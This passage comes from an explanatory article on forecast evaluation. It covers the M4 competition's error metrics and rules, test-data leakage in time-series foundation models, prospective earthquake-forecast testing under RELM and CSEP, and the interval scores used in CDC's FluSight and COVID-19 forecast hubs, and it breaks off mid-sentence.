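| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 |
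| Weekly | 359 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 |

The M4 organisers scored the 49 valid entries alongside ten benchmarks and two standard statistical methods, so every entry was compared with simple methods. The benchmarks, whose code the organisers published, included the naive forecast, Naive 2, two basic neural networks and "Comb", the plain average of three simple smoothing methods.

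Two metrics decided the ranking of point forecasts. Let $y_t$ be the actual value at time $t$, $f_t$ the forecast, $T$ the number of known values and $h$ the number to forecast. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}\frac{|y_t - f_t|}{(|y_t| + |f_t|)/2}$$

The mean absolute scaled error divides the average miss by the average error that a seasonal naive forecast would have made on the known part of the series:

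$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}|y_t - f_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the season, such as 12 for monthly data, or 1 if the data have no seasonality. The organisers divided each entrant's average sMAPE and average MASE by those of Naive 2 and took the mean of the two ratios, called the overall weighted average (OWA). An OWA below 1 means the entrant was more accurate than Naive 2 on this combined measure.

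Entrants could also submit 95% prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time. The interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, then divides the sum by the same scale as MASE. Very wide ranges therefore score badly, as do narrow ones that often miss.

### Percentage errors near zero

Suppose a shop sold 9, 11, 8, 10 and 9 units of a product in the last five months. The month-to-month changes are 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the MASE scale is 2. In the next three months it sells 10, 10 and 1.

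| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | MASE | sMAPE | Ordinary percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 10 | 10 | 1 | | | |
| Forecaster A | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.83 | 47.6% | 166.7% |
| Forecaster B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 44.4% | 33.3% |

A missed by 5 units in total and B by 10, but B scores better on both percentage measures because A's miss came in the month with very low sales. If the shop had sold nothing in the third month, the ordinary percentage error for that month would have been infinite for any forecast other than zero, and the sMAPE would have been 200% whether the forecast was 0.01 or 1,000.

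sMAPE is also asymmetric, despite its name. When the outcome is 10, a forecast of 5 has an sMAPE of 66.7% and a forecast of 15 has an sMAPE of 40%, so a forecaster who is unsure does better to forecast high.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, advised against every measure that the M and M3 organisers had used, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. They showed that percentage errors became infinite or undefined on ordinary data, including stock returns and the sales of a lubricant. MASE cannot be calculated if the known part of a series never changes. Because its scale comes from the naive method's past errors, usually one step ahead, a MASE above 1 at a long horizon does not mean that the forecast was less accurate than the naive one at that horizon.

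### What the organisers changed

The M4 organisers adopted MASE but kept sMAPE for half of the OWA. Entrants knew this in advance, as Gneiting asks, but the two measures reward different forecasts. The best forecast under MASE is the median of the forecaster's predictive distribution, and the best under sMAPE is a different value, so an entrant had to aim somewhere between them. *Learning from Forecasting Competitions* (Fildes, 2020), a commentary on M4, called the choice of error measures "less satisfactory" and noted that the results of earlier competitions had always depended on the measure.

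Other objections came early enough to change the rules. In November 2017, before the launch, Hyndman complained that the organisers would not score prediction intervals, that they planned to use only yearly, quarterly and monthly data, and that entrants could submit an executable file instead of source code. In a reply that Hyndman published, Makridakis argued that asking for full probability distributions would exclude more than 95% of methods, and that someone who hoped to use a method on the stock market would not hand over its code.

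He still gave way on much of it. Hyndman reported in *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017) that by December the guidelines included a prize for prediction intervals, a requirement that most entrants post their code, and weekly, daily and hourly series. The organisers later fully replicated almost half of the submitted methods, including the top nine. All of this was possible only because the draft rules appeared before the results.

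M5, held in 2020, used daily sales from Walmart shops, where many products sell nothing on most days. The organisers dropped percentage errors and scored point forecasts on a scaled squared error, weighted by the value of sales. Absolute error would have been a poor choice because it rewards forecasting the median, which is zero for a product that sells on one day in three. In M6, entrants had to forecast real financial assets before the prices existed. M6 used the ranked probability score over five bands, as the AI Weather Quest does.

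### Simple, combined and machine-learning methods in M4

Sixteen methods had a lower sMAPE than Comb, an average of three simple methods, so at least two-thirds of the entries failed to beat it. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, beat Comb by 9.4% with a method that combined exponential smoothing, a classic statistical method, with a neural network trained across many series. The runner-up used machine learning to weight several statistical methods. The organisers' 2018 results paper, *The M4 Competition*, counted 12 combinations among the 17 most accurate methods.

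None of the six entrants that used machine learning alone beat Comb, and only one beat Naive 2, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*.

More accurate methods also took much longer to compute. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that the naive forecast took 12 seconds, while leading methods took days or weeks. A company with millions of products may reasonably prefer the naive forecast.

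Withholding the data did not prevent all leakage. A team from the University of Tartu came second on the daily series partly by noticing that some of them were highly correlated. The team later attributed some of this success to leakage. The series covered different periods, so the known part of one could overlap in time with the withheld part of another.

### The organisers' own predictions

Two and a half months before the competition ended, the organisers also recorded ten predictions about the results. They expected simple methods to come close to the best ones, combinations to beat the methods they were made from, prediction intervals to be too narrow, and most machine-learning methods to do no better than statistical ones.

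They then graded their own ten predictions. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that at least six were entirely correct, two were partly correct, one needed more information and one was wrong. Although they did the grading themselves, the dated list prevents them from claiming afterwards that they had expected Smyl's hybrid to win by so much.

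The test was weaker than a blind one, though, because the organisers already held the withheld values and could have scored their own benchmarks on them before writing their predictions about simple methods. They had also compared machine-learning and statistical methods on 1,045 of the M3 series and found the statistical ones more accurate, so their prediction about machine learning extended a result they had an interest in defending.

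Grading the predictions also took judgment. The organisers classed Smyl's winning method as a hybrid, while Fildes called it a machine-learning method. This disagreement doesn't affect a prediction about "most" machine-learning methods, but it would have affected the grading of a prediction about the best one. An outside grader and a definition written beforehand would have settled how to class the method. For M5, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos lodged ten predictions five days before the launch, when no entries existed, but they again did the grading themselves (*Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition*, 2021).

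### Weak baselines and convenient datasets

Outside the competitions, researchers choose which methods to compare with their own. Hyndman (2018), in *A forecast ensemble benchmark*, described receiving papers every week whose new methods failed to beat even the simplest benchmark, and rejecting them without review. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes papers at leading AI conferences, including some prize winners, that used inadequate baselines, such as models with no seasonal component on strongly seasonal data. In other papers, researchers trained their own model to minimise absolute error and the competing models to minimise squared error, then compared them on absolute error. The competing models were therefore trained to forecast the mean, although the median is the forecast that minimises expected absolute error.

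The choice of datasets gives researchers just as much freedom. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a researcher could have made any one of 46% of the models look like the best by picking four test datasets to suit it.

Even M4's 100,000 series may not resemble the ones a particular user cares about. Fildes compared M4's daily business series with daily data from a retail study. The same smoothing method had an sMAPE of 1.7% on the M4 series and 11.1% on the retail data, and it beat a seasonal naive forecast by 15% and 27% respectively. Fildes concluded that each organisation should run a competition on its own data and use M4 only to shortlist methods.

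Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, tried to fix both problems with 100 tasks from seven fields. In 46 of them, the model also receives related information, such as planned promotions or the weather. None of the eight earlier benchmarks in their comparison had any such tasks, although shops usually know their own promotions when they forecast sales. Using related information raised the skill of Chronos-2, the leading model, from 40.9% to 47.0% on 42 tasks where this information changes over time.

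Their baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, and a model's skill is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios of its errors to the baseline's. Halving the error on one task and doubling it on another therefore cancel out. On MASE, Chronos-2 had a skill of 35.5%, compared with 16.4% for an ensemble of statistical methods. Pure machine learning did badly in M4, but seven years later every pretrained model in the main results beat that ensemble. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and some of them also built Chronos-2, so results from other groups are stronger evidence.

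### Test series in the training data

Chronos-2 is a time-series foundation model, a large neural network trained on a vast collection of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. Such models may have been trained on the test data, a problem that can also affect language models but that the M3 researchers did not have.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 of these models and found 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to train any of the models. Dataset names don't reliably show overlap, since one electricity dataset circulates under at least three names. The training data for Chronos, an earlier model, included solar power data from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, tests models on the Alabama part of this data, resampled to hourly and other intervals.

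*GIFT-Eval* (2024) estimated the effect of leakage by training new versions of the Moirai model on data that excluded the test set and comparing them with the originals. The originals usually scored better on the affected datasets, and their advantage grew at longer horizons. The training data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain all of the difference.

A model can also benefit from training on series that merely resemble the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment with public transport in Madrid, where researchers withheld the metro data and trained a model on data from buses, trains and roads. The average error on the metro was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period. It fell to 248 when the training data ran through the test period, presumably because events that reduced bus use that month also reduced metro use.

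Meyer's team then tried a case where the related series were only a small part of the training data. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 index through the Covid crash of 2020. When the training data for the seven indices ran through 2020, the average error up to 1 May was about 190, compared with 217 when it stopped in December 2019. After 1 May, the two versions had almost equal errors. The result shows that leakage can matter even when it is diluted, but the team acknowledged that nobody knows how large the effect is in full-sized models.

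Outsiders cannot easily check for any of this. A model's error may be low because it memorised a series, or only because the series is smooth. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an audit that found detection methods borrowed from text models unreliable for this reason. Shchur and colleagues therefore rely on developers to declare which tasks overlap with their training data. They replace a model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model with no declared overlap.

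The substitution keeps every model on the same 100 tasks and removes most of the benefit of training on them. But it means that 28% of Moirai-2.0's task scores are Chronos-Bolt's, and a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt would gain by declaring an overlap. When the team instead dropped ten leaked tasks and left out Moirai-2.0, the other models ranked in the same order.

Researchers also disagree on what developers should declare. Shchur and colleagues do not count training on hourly values of a series as leakage if the test uses daily values. Meyer and colleagues think it should count, because both versions show the same rises and falls.

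### Forecasts lodged before the data exist

*Rethinking Evaluation* concludes that a fair test must use only data from after the latest training date of any model being tested. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform from the same university, applies this rule through what its builders call forecast pre-registration. At a fixed time each day, entrants receive the history of a set of electricity series. They must upload forecasts before the next value arrives, which gives them 14 minutes for some series.

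The first published results, for 186 series in 2025, are nevertheless a backtest. The builders replayed the year and let each model join only from its release date. They rated the models as chess players are rated, using head-to-head results from the rounds that both models entered. Chronos-2 came first with a rating of 1,289 and TiRex second with 1,270, but their confidence intervals overlapped widely. The seasonal naive forecast was rated 922. Two versions of VisionTS++, a pretrained model, were rated lower, though their intervals overlapped with that of the seasonal naive forecast.

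TiRex had a lower average MASE than Chronos-2, 0.68 against 0.73. The builders suggest it makes fewer large errors. But Chronos-2 came out in October and TiRex in May, so the averages cover different parts of the year, and autumn may have been harder to forecast.

A benchmark can combine a backtest with a live test if it labels each one. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a preregistered comparison of forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, includes one test on data from after the models' release and another on forecasts logged as time passes. The researchers state that the first test is not live, because they made its forecasts after the outcomes were known. They also disclose that they log the forecasts in the second test a few hours after the nominal start, when most but not all of the 96 target hours are still to come.

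Shchur and colleagues object that live tests are too slow for model developers, who need to see immediately where a change helped. How long a live test takes depends on the data. TS-Arena's rounds last one to three days because electricity figures arrive every few minutes, but a live test of M4's yearly series would take six years.

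## Earthquake forecasts: models lodged years before the test

Seismologists accept waiting years to test a forecasting model. Large earthquakes are rare, so researchers who test a model on past ones have few to work with and have usually seen them all while building it. A model can therefore fit the catalogue well but forecast badly. Bray and Schoenberg (2013), in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, attribute the shift to prospective tests to concerns about selected data, overfitting and irreproducible results. For example, they report that alarms issued when a region becomes unusually active typically did no better in prospective tests than a naive forecast made by smoothing the map of past earthquakes.

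The choice of model matters because long-term forecasts influence building codes and insurance rates. *On the Testing of Seismicity Models* (2011) notes that the makers of hazard maps differ widely in how they use historical records, small earthquakes and geological zones.

### The California experiment

In 2000, seismologists formed the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group, with support from the Southern California Earthquake Center and the US Geological Survey. They decided to submit rival forecasts instead of negotiating a consensus model. Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues describe the rules that the members agreed on in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*.

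The test area was California and a margin of about one degree around it, divided into 7,682 cells of 0.1 by 0.1 degrees. Each cell had 41 magnitude bins, from 4.95 up to 8.95 and above. For each of these roughly 315,000 bins, forecasters gave the number of earthquakes they expected between 1 January 2006 and 1 January 2011, often as small as 0.0001, and they could not update it later.

The group named one national catalogue as the record of what happened and took its magnitudes as given. Because any catalogue contains measurement errors, the testers also ran the tests on 1,000 altered copies, shifting each earthquake's location and magnitude within its likely error. One very large earthquake could trigger enough aftershocks to dominate the five-year record, so the test also needed a rule for aftershocks. Twelve forecasts covered only main shocks, which a standard algorithm picked out of the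 catalogue, and five covered all earthquakes.

Forecasters could "mask" cells where they thought their model did not apply, and the testers then scored the model only on the remaining cells. One team found errors in its forecasts and sent corrected versions in November 2006. The organisers kept the originals in the test and opened a second comparison, which included the corrected versions and counted only earthquakes after the correction.

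A testing centre ran the tests automatically, and the forecast files were public. But Schorlemmer and David Jackson, who were both on the team that reported the results, had each co-written a forecast, and Jackson's came out best. The safeguards against bias were the frozen files, the agreed tests and a 5% significance level set in advance.

### The number test and the likelihood test

Suppose a region has two cells, north and south. The expected number of earthquakes is 1.8 in the north and 0.2 in the south under forecast A, and 1 in each under forecast B. Two earthquakes then occur.

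The number test ignores location and asks whether the total is plausible. Under the Poisson distribution that RELM agreed to use, the probability of $n$ earthquakes when the forecast expects $\lambda$ is

$$P(n \mid \lambda) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

Both forecasts have an expected total of 2 earthquakes, so under each the probability of two or fewer is $e^{-2}(1 + 2 + 2) \approx 0.68$. The test rejects a forecast if this probability is below 0.025 or above 0.975, so both pass. The test could never reject a forecast of 2 as too high, because even a total of zero has a probability of 0.14.

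The likelihood test also uses location. Testers multiply the probabilities that the forecast gave to the observed count in each bin, in practice by adding their logarithms. They then simulate many catalogues assuming the forecast is true, and find the share that are less likely than the real one. They reject the forecast if that share is below 0.05.

| | Both earthquakes in the north | Both in the south |
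|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under A | 0.219 | 0.003 |
| Likelihood under B | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Share of A's simulations less likely | 0.54 | 0.009 |
| Share of B's simulations less likely | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If both earthquakes strike in the south, A fails and B passes. If both strike in the north, both models pass. The test does not penalise B for being vague, even though A gave this second outcome more than three times the probability that B did.

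The likelihood test is also a poor way to rank forecasts, because it compares each one with its own simulations. Bray and Schoenberg point to a comparison of five RELM models in which the model with the highest likelihood came closest to rejection. RELM's third test compared two forecasts directly, using the difference between their log-likelihoods. It simulated catalogues first from one forecast and then from the other, and the two runs could seem to disagree. According to Bray and Schoenberg, even seismologists with good statistical training described such results as "somewhat mixed" when one model clearly fitted better.

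### What the five years showed

Halfway through the test, the catalogue held twelve target earthquakes, nine of them main shocks. Five of the twelve main-shock forecasts had failed the number test because they predicted too many earthquakes. Only two failed in the second comparison, which left out about the first ten months. Masking reduced the evidence further, as eight of the twelve forecasts had only two earthquakes inside the cells they covered.

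The best forecast was less sensitive to the dates. Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and Jackson made it by smoothing the locations of past earthquakes, including thousands as small as magnitude 2, on the theory that large earthquakes occur where small ones do. In both main-shock comparisons, the direct test rejected every rival in favour of their forecast and never rejected theirs in favour of a rival. Some rivals used fault slip rates or satellite measurements of ground deformation.

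*Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) reported a final count of 31 target earthquakes. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) reported that the smoothing approach did well on several metrics and that the model behind California's official hazard map later incorporated it.

### CSEP's testing centres and archive

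The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of researchers, took over the California experiment and extended its rules to testing centres in Europe, Japan and New Zealand. The Italian experiment that Werner and colleagues examined was one result.

CSEP's main change was to collect models as well as forecasts. For daily forecasts, research teams handed over their code. The centre installed it, gave every model the same earthquake data and ran them all at midnight each day, without the modellers' involvement. It dated each submission, tested it only on later earthquakes, and stored the inputs so that anyone could repeat a calculation.

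CSEP has since moved away from relying on a single centre, according to *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025). In 2022 CSEP released pyCSEP, a free software package with the standard tests, and later floatCSEP, which packages an experiment's rules, data and models so that others can rerun it. Serafini and colleagues also published more than 50,000 daily forecasts for California, made between 2007 and 2018, as a benchmark.

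Nobody can change the stored forecasts, so scoring them is a prospective test no matter when it happens. Testing a new model on the same period is only a backtest, as is testing one on the M3 series now that their actual values are public.

### The parimutuel gambling score

Masking had left RELM with forecasts that covered different parts of the map. The parimutuel gambling score, which Jiancang Zhuang proposed in 2010 and extended with Jeremy Zechar in 2014, seemed to solve this. In each cell, every forecaster bets one unit, divided between "at least one earthquake" and "none" according to their probabilities. Those who bet on the actual outcome share the pool in proportion to their bets, and a forecaster with no view on a cell sits out. If $p_i$ is one forecaster's probability and $\bar p$ is the average of all the players' probabilities, the score is

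$$\frac{p_i}{\bar p} - 1 \;\text{ if an earthquake occurs,} \qquad \frac{1-p_i}{1-\bar p} - 1 \;\text{ if none does}$$

Higher is better. The score needs no separate baseline and can compare alarms with probabilities, and several CSEP evaluations used it. Serafini and colleagues then examined whether it was proper. If the true probability is $p^*$, the expected score is

$$\frac{(p_i - \bar p)(p^* - \bar p)}{\bar p(1 - \bar p)}$$

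With two forecasters, this score favours the one closer to the truth, and on average it ranks them as the Brier score does. With three or more, the score is improper. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0.1%, 0.033% and 0.5%. The average forecast is 0.21%, and their expected scores are 0.0006, 0.0009 and −0.0015. The second forecaster scores higher than the first, whose forecast is exactly right, despite understating the risk threefold.

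This happens because the third forecaster pulls the average above the truth, and the formula then rewards anyone for being further below that average. When the other forecasts are too low, it rewards exaggeration instead. A new entrant can therefore reverse the order of two existing models, and the range of wrong forecasts that beat the truth widens as more players join. An agency that chose its model this way could end up issuing needless alarms or failing to issue necessary ones. (Epidemiologists found a comparable flaw in a score for influenza forecasts.)

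The two-player version can also mislead if an evaluator plays each model against the same reference and ranks the models by their winnings. Serafini's team calculated the results for 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 0.1%. One forecast gave the correct probability, another gave a third of it, and the reference was five times too high. The team preferred one forecast over the other only when a confidence interval for the difference in their scores excluded zero.

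| Score | Prefers the correct forecast | Prefers the low forecast | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 20.8% | 0.05% | 79.1% |
| Logarithmic | 30.3% | 0.05% | 69.6% |
| Gambling, against the reference | 0.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

In a repeat of the comparison that treated a real five-year forecast for Italy as the truth, the gambling score again ranked a scaled-down copy above the original. The table also shows that when only about ten of 10,000 cells will have an earthquake, even the proper scores usually cannot distinguish a correct forecast from one that is wrong by a factor of three.

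Serafini's team advises against using the gambling score to compare more than two forecasts, and urges care even with two. They recommend the Brier or logarithmic score, and want anyone who proposes a new score to test it first on data simulated from a known model. Their suggestion to compare masked forecasts by average Brier score, even when the models cover different cells, is weaker because it rewards forecasters for choosing quiet cells. A forecaster who gives the true probability expects a Brier score of about 0.001 in cells with a 0.1% risk, but 0.09 in cells with a 10% risk. Limiting the comparison to cells that both models cover avoids this problem.

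CSEP's recent work does not use the gambling score. The two comparison measures that the database article lists for pyCSEP are based on information gain, as is the one in CSEP's latest California evaluation. Serafini and Maximilian Werner worked on the critique and on both later papers. This change in what CSEP researchers use may owe something to habit as well as to the critique, because likelihood measures were already part of RELM's original rules.

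### What the waiting costs

Thirty-one earthquakes occurred during the five years, but they were not all independent evidence. Of the twelve in the first half, four struck within eleven days and about 15 kilometres of one another in February 2008. The five years may also not have been typical. Schorlemmer and Zechar's team counted earthquakes in 29 earlier periods of two and a half years and found an average of 15.5 with a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 4 for a Poisson distribution with the same average. Werner and colleagues also found more variation in Italy than a Poisson distribution would predict.

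Models also become outdated after they are lodged. The RELM teams lodged their forecasts by the end of 2005, and the main results appeared in 2013. One of the daily models that CSEP ran until 2018 used settings fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984. Freezing a model also preserves its mistakes. Another daily model forecast moderate earthquakes at more than 4,000 times the rate its designers had published, probably because of an error in the code.

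Because forecasts had to fit its bins, RELM did not accept alarms or forecasts of which fault would rupture. In *Earthquake likelihood model testing*, Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2007) conceded that anyone with a fault-based model would have to convert it to the grid first. Some seismologists argue that such experiments are the wrong way to judge California's official hazard model, which combines expert opinion with several kinds of data. Bray and Schoenberg answer that exempting a model from tests against new data goes against basic scientific principles. The seismologists' objection gives some reason to question a particular grid or a five-year window, but no reason to avoid prospective tests altogether.

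### Re-scoring old forecasts

Because CSEP keeps the original forecasts, researchers can fix a faulty test without waiting for new earthquakes. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, did this for Italy. They scored weekly forecasts from three models in the Italian experiment, and from two weighted averages of those models, over 5,514 days.

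Part of their argument rescues the old likelihood comparison from the Poisson problem. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the forecast, the penalty for expecting $x$ earthquakes when $y$ occur is

$$S(x, y) = x - y \ln x$$

If the true mean is $\mu$ and the forecast mean is $x$, the expected penalty is $x - \mu \ln x$. Its slope is $1 - \mu/x$, which is zero only at $x = \mu$. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the true mean, whether or not the counts follow a Poisson distribution. A wrong Poisson assumption does distort the pass-or-fail tests, because they depend on how widely counts should vary.

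Brehmer and colleagues also scored the models by squared error, which is equally valid for forecasts of a mean. One of the weighted averages narrowly beat the best single model on the Poisson score (2.69 against 2.71), but squared error reversed their order. The other three models ranked the same on both scores, so the choice of metric affects which model comes first but not which comes last. The weighted average also had an advantage, because its designers published it in 2023, after the test period had ended.

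Re-scoring again lets researchers choose a metric after the outcomes are known. Publishing the original test beside the new one makes it easier to detect a metric chosen because it gives a preferred result.

### The latest prospective results

In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 models that had made daily forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above at some time between August 2007 and August 2018. Lowering the threshold from magnitude 4.95 gave them 597 earthquakes, which largely answers the complaint that there were too few events, although many belonged to the same sequences.

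Only two of the 21 models passed the original number test. The team then replaced the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which has a separate parameter for how much counts vary, estimated from California's historical record. Twenty models passed this second test. It is fairer because it allows for the clustering of earthquakes, which seismologists had known about for decades. But it is also lenient, and one model passed even though its total was off by about 44%.

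Fifteen models forecast the locations acceptably, and all but one passed both tests of the magnitudes. None predicted the large earthquakes. On the days the main sequences began, every available model forecast too few earthquakes. After the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, the forecasts stayed too low for two days before some rose to match the observed counts. In the two weeks after other major shocks, more than 80% of the models gave plausible daily counts.

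Bayona and colleagues used the Helmstetter group's smoothed map as a baseline. The map does not change from day to day, and it had outperformed other models of its kind over 15 years. They measured each daily model's gain in log-likelihood over the map per cell in which an earthquake struck. From 2013 to 2016, the best daily model gained 4.16, so it gave the observed pattern about 64 times the likelihood per active cell that the map did. Most of this advantage presumably comes from reacting to aftershocks, which a fixed map cannot do. During a 2012 swarm of earthquakes with no single main shock, the leading daily models had no significant advantage over the map, and one model did worse in several periods.

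In the later periods, newer models generally beat older ones at forecasting the same earthquakes, which is good evidence of progress because none of them could have been fitted to data on those earthquakes. But the models made their last forecasts in August 2018, and the full evaluation did not appear until August 2026, a delay that the rarity of earthquakes cannot explain.

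## Epidemic forecasts: one format, one baseline and a weekly deadline

Influenza forecasters learn how accurate their forecasts were much sooner than seismologists do, because influenza returns every winter and US hospitals report new cases every week. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has run a forecasting challenge called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. It skipped only 2020–21, when there was little influenza, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. In April 2020, CDC and Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched a similar project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Outside teams submit forecasts each week in a common format, and the organisers publish them and compare them all with the same baseline.

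### The weekly routine

The main target in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* is the number of patients admitted to hospital each week with confirmed influenza, nationally and in each state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. CDC releases the previous week's figures on Wednesday, and teams must submit by 11 p.m. Eastern Time that day. For the season's first deadline, 19 November 2025, CDC invited forecasts for the weeks ending on 22 and 29 November and 6 and 13 December. Teams could choose which weeks and places to cover.

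Teams submit quantiles instead of a single number. A team thinks there is a 90% chance that the outcome will be at or below its 0.9 quantile. The COVID-19 hub asked for 23 quantiles, at levels 0.01 and 0.025, then every 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, then 0.975 and 0.99. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles form a 90% prediction interval. FluSight had earlier asked for the probability that the outcome would fall in each of a fixed set of bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, argue that sensible bins are hard to choose in a new outbreak, when the numbers vary enormously between places and weeks.

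The forecasts go into a public archive. By May 2022, the COVID-19 hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

The organisers add two forecasts of their own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline's median is last week's number, and the width of its intervals depends on how much the weekly numbers have changed in the past. The ensemble combines the teams' forecasts. The COVID-19 hub at first averaged the teams' values at each quantile, then switched to the median in July 2020 (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*). If three teams forecast 100, 110 and 900, the average is 370 but the median is 110, so one extreme forecast has little effect on the median. More complex ensembles were modestly more accurate, but their performance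 varied more.

### What the teams and the agency gain

The CDC gets a single forecast to publish and a record that shows how far to trust it. Health officials can use such forecasts to plan staffing and supplies. The teams get a free test against their rivals on live data, and some public credit. Cramer and colleagues' evaluation lists more than 250 authors, including several with no institution and one at a Maryland high school.

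Taking part may also improve the forecasts. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines et al., 2026) found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to be more accurate, though the link was significant in only four of the ten seasons studied. Teams may learn from the feedback, but the pattern could also arise because weak teams drop out sooner.

The hub asked less of teams than the earthquake testing centres, which collected the models as well as their forecasts. Teams could use any data or code, which made it easier to join. But the organisers couldn't remove a data source from a model and rerun it to see whether that source had helped. Cramer and colleagues could report only that the best models used varied data.

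### The interval score and the weighted interval score

Suppose a forecaster gives a central prediction interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}$$

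Lower scores are better. Each unit by which the outcome falls outside the forecast interval adds 4 points for a 50% interval and 40 points, the same multiplier M4 used, for a 95% interval.

The penalty of $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper. Raising the lower end by one unit takes one point off the score for width but adds $2/\alpha$ points whenever the outcome falls below that end. The two effects balance when the outcome has probability $\alpha/2$ of falling below that end, which is where an honest forecaster would put the lower end. The same reasoning applies to the upper end.

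The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the median, $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a cautious team forecasts a median of 50 admissions, a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and a 90% interval of 20 to 90. Then 30 patients arrive. The median is off by 20. The 50% interval has a width of 20 and misses by 10, so it scores $20 + 4 \times 10 = 60$. The 90% interval contains the outcome and scores its width, 70. The WIS is therefore

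$$\frac{0.5 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 70}{2.5} = 11.4$$

A confident team has the same median but gives a 50% interval of 47 to 53 and a 90% interval of 42 to 60.

| Patients admitted | Cautious team's WIS | Confident team's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 11.4 | 16.6 |

The confident team gains 2.4 points in the first case and loses 5.2 in the second. It comes out ahead only if weeks like the first are more than about twice as common as weeks like the second.

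With many intervals, the WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which weather researchers adapt for extremes by adding weights. The WIS is in the same units as the data, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

Unlike the logarithmic score, the WIS also gives credit for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds. The first has a mean of 60, and the second has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. 190 patients then need beds. The first forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for each forecast's 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second, so the second was more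 useful, though both were far too low.

Because the WIS is measured in patients, large states dominate a simple average. For 2023–24, CDC took logarithms of the counts before scoring, so that a forecast of half the true number receives about the same penalty in California as in Alaska.

### The dispute over the multi-bin score

FluSight's organisers judged the first season qualitatively and introduced the logarithmic score in 2014–15, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. They modified it before the next season. Teams were then forecasting the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide, and the weeks in which the season would start and peak. The modified score also counted the probability in the bins next to the correct one. In an example from CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team assigns probabilities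 of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to a start in weeks 44, 45 and 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores $\ln(0.6) = -0.51$ (higher is better). The organisers later widened the margin for the illness percentages to five bins on either side.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that this score was improper, as the gambling score for earthquakes later proved to be. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks all three equally likely. An honest forecast expects

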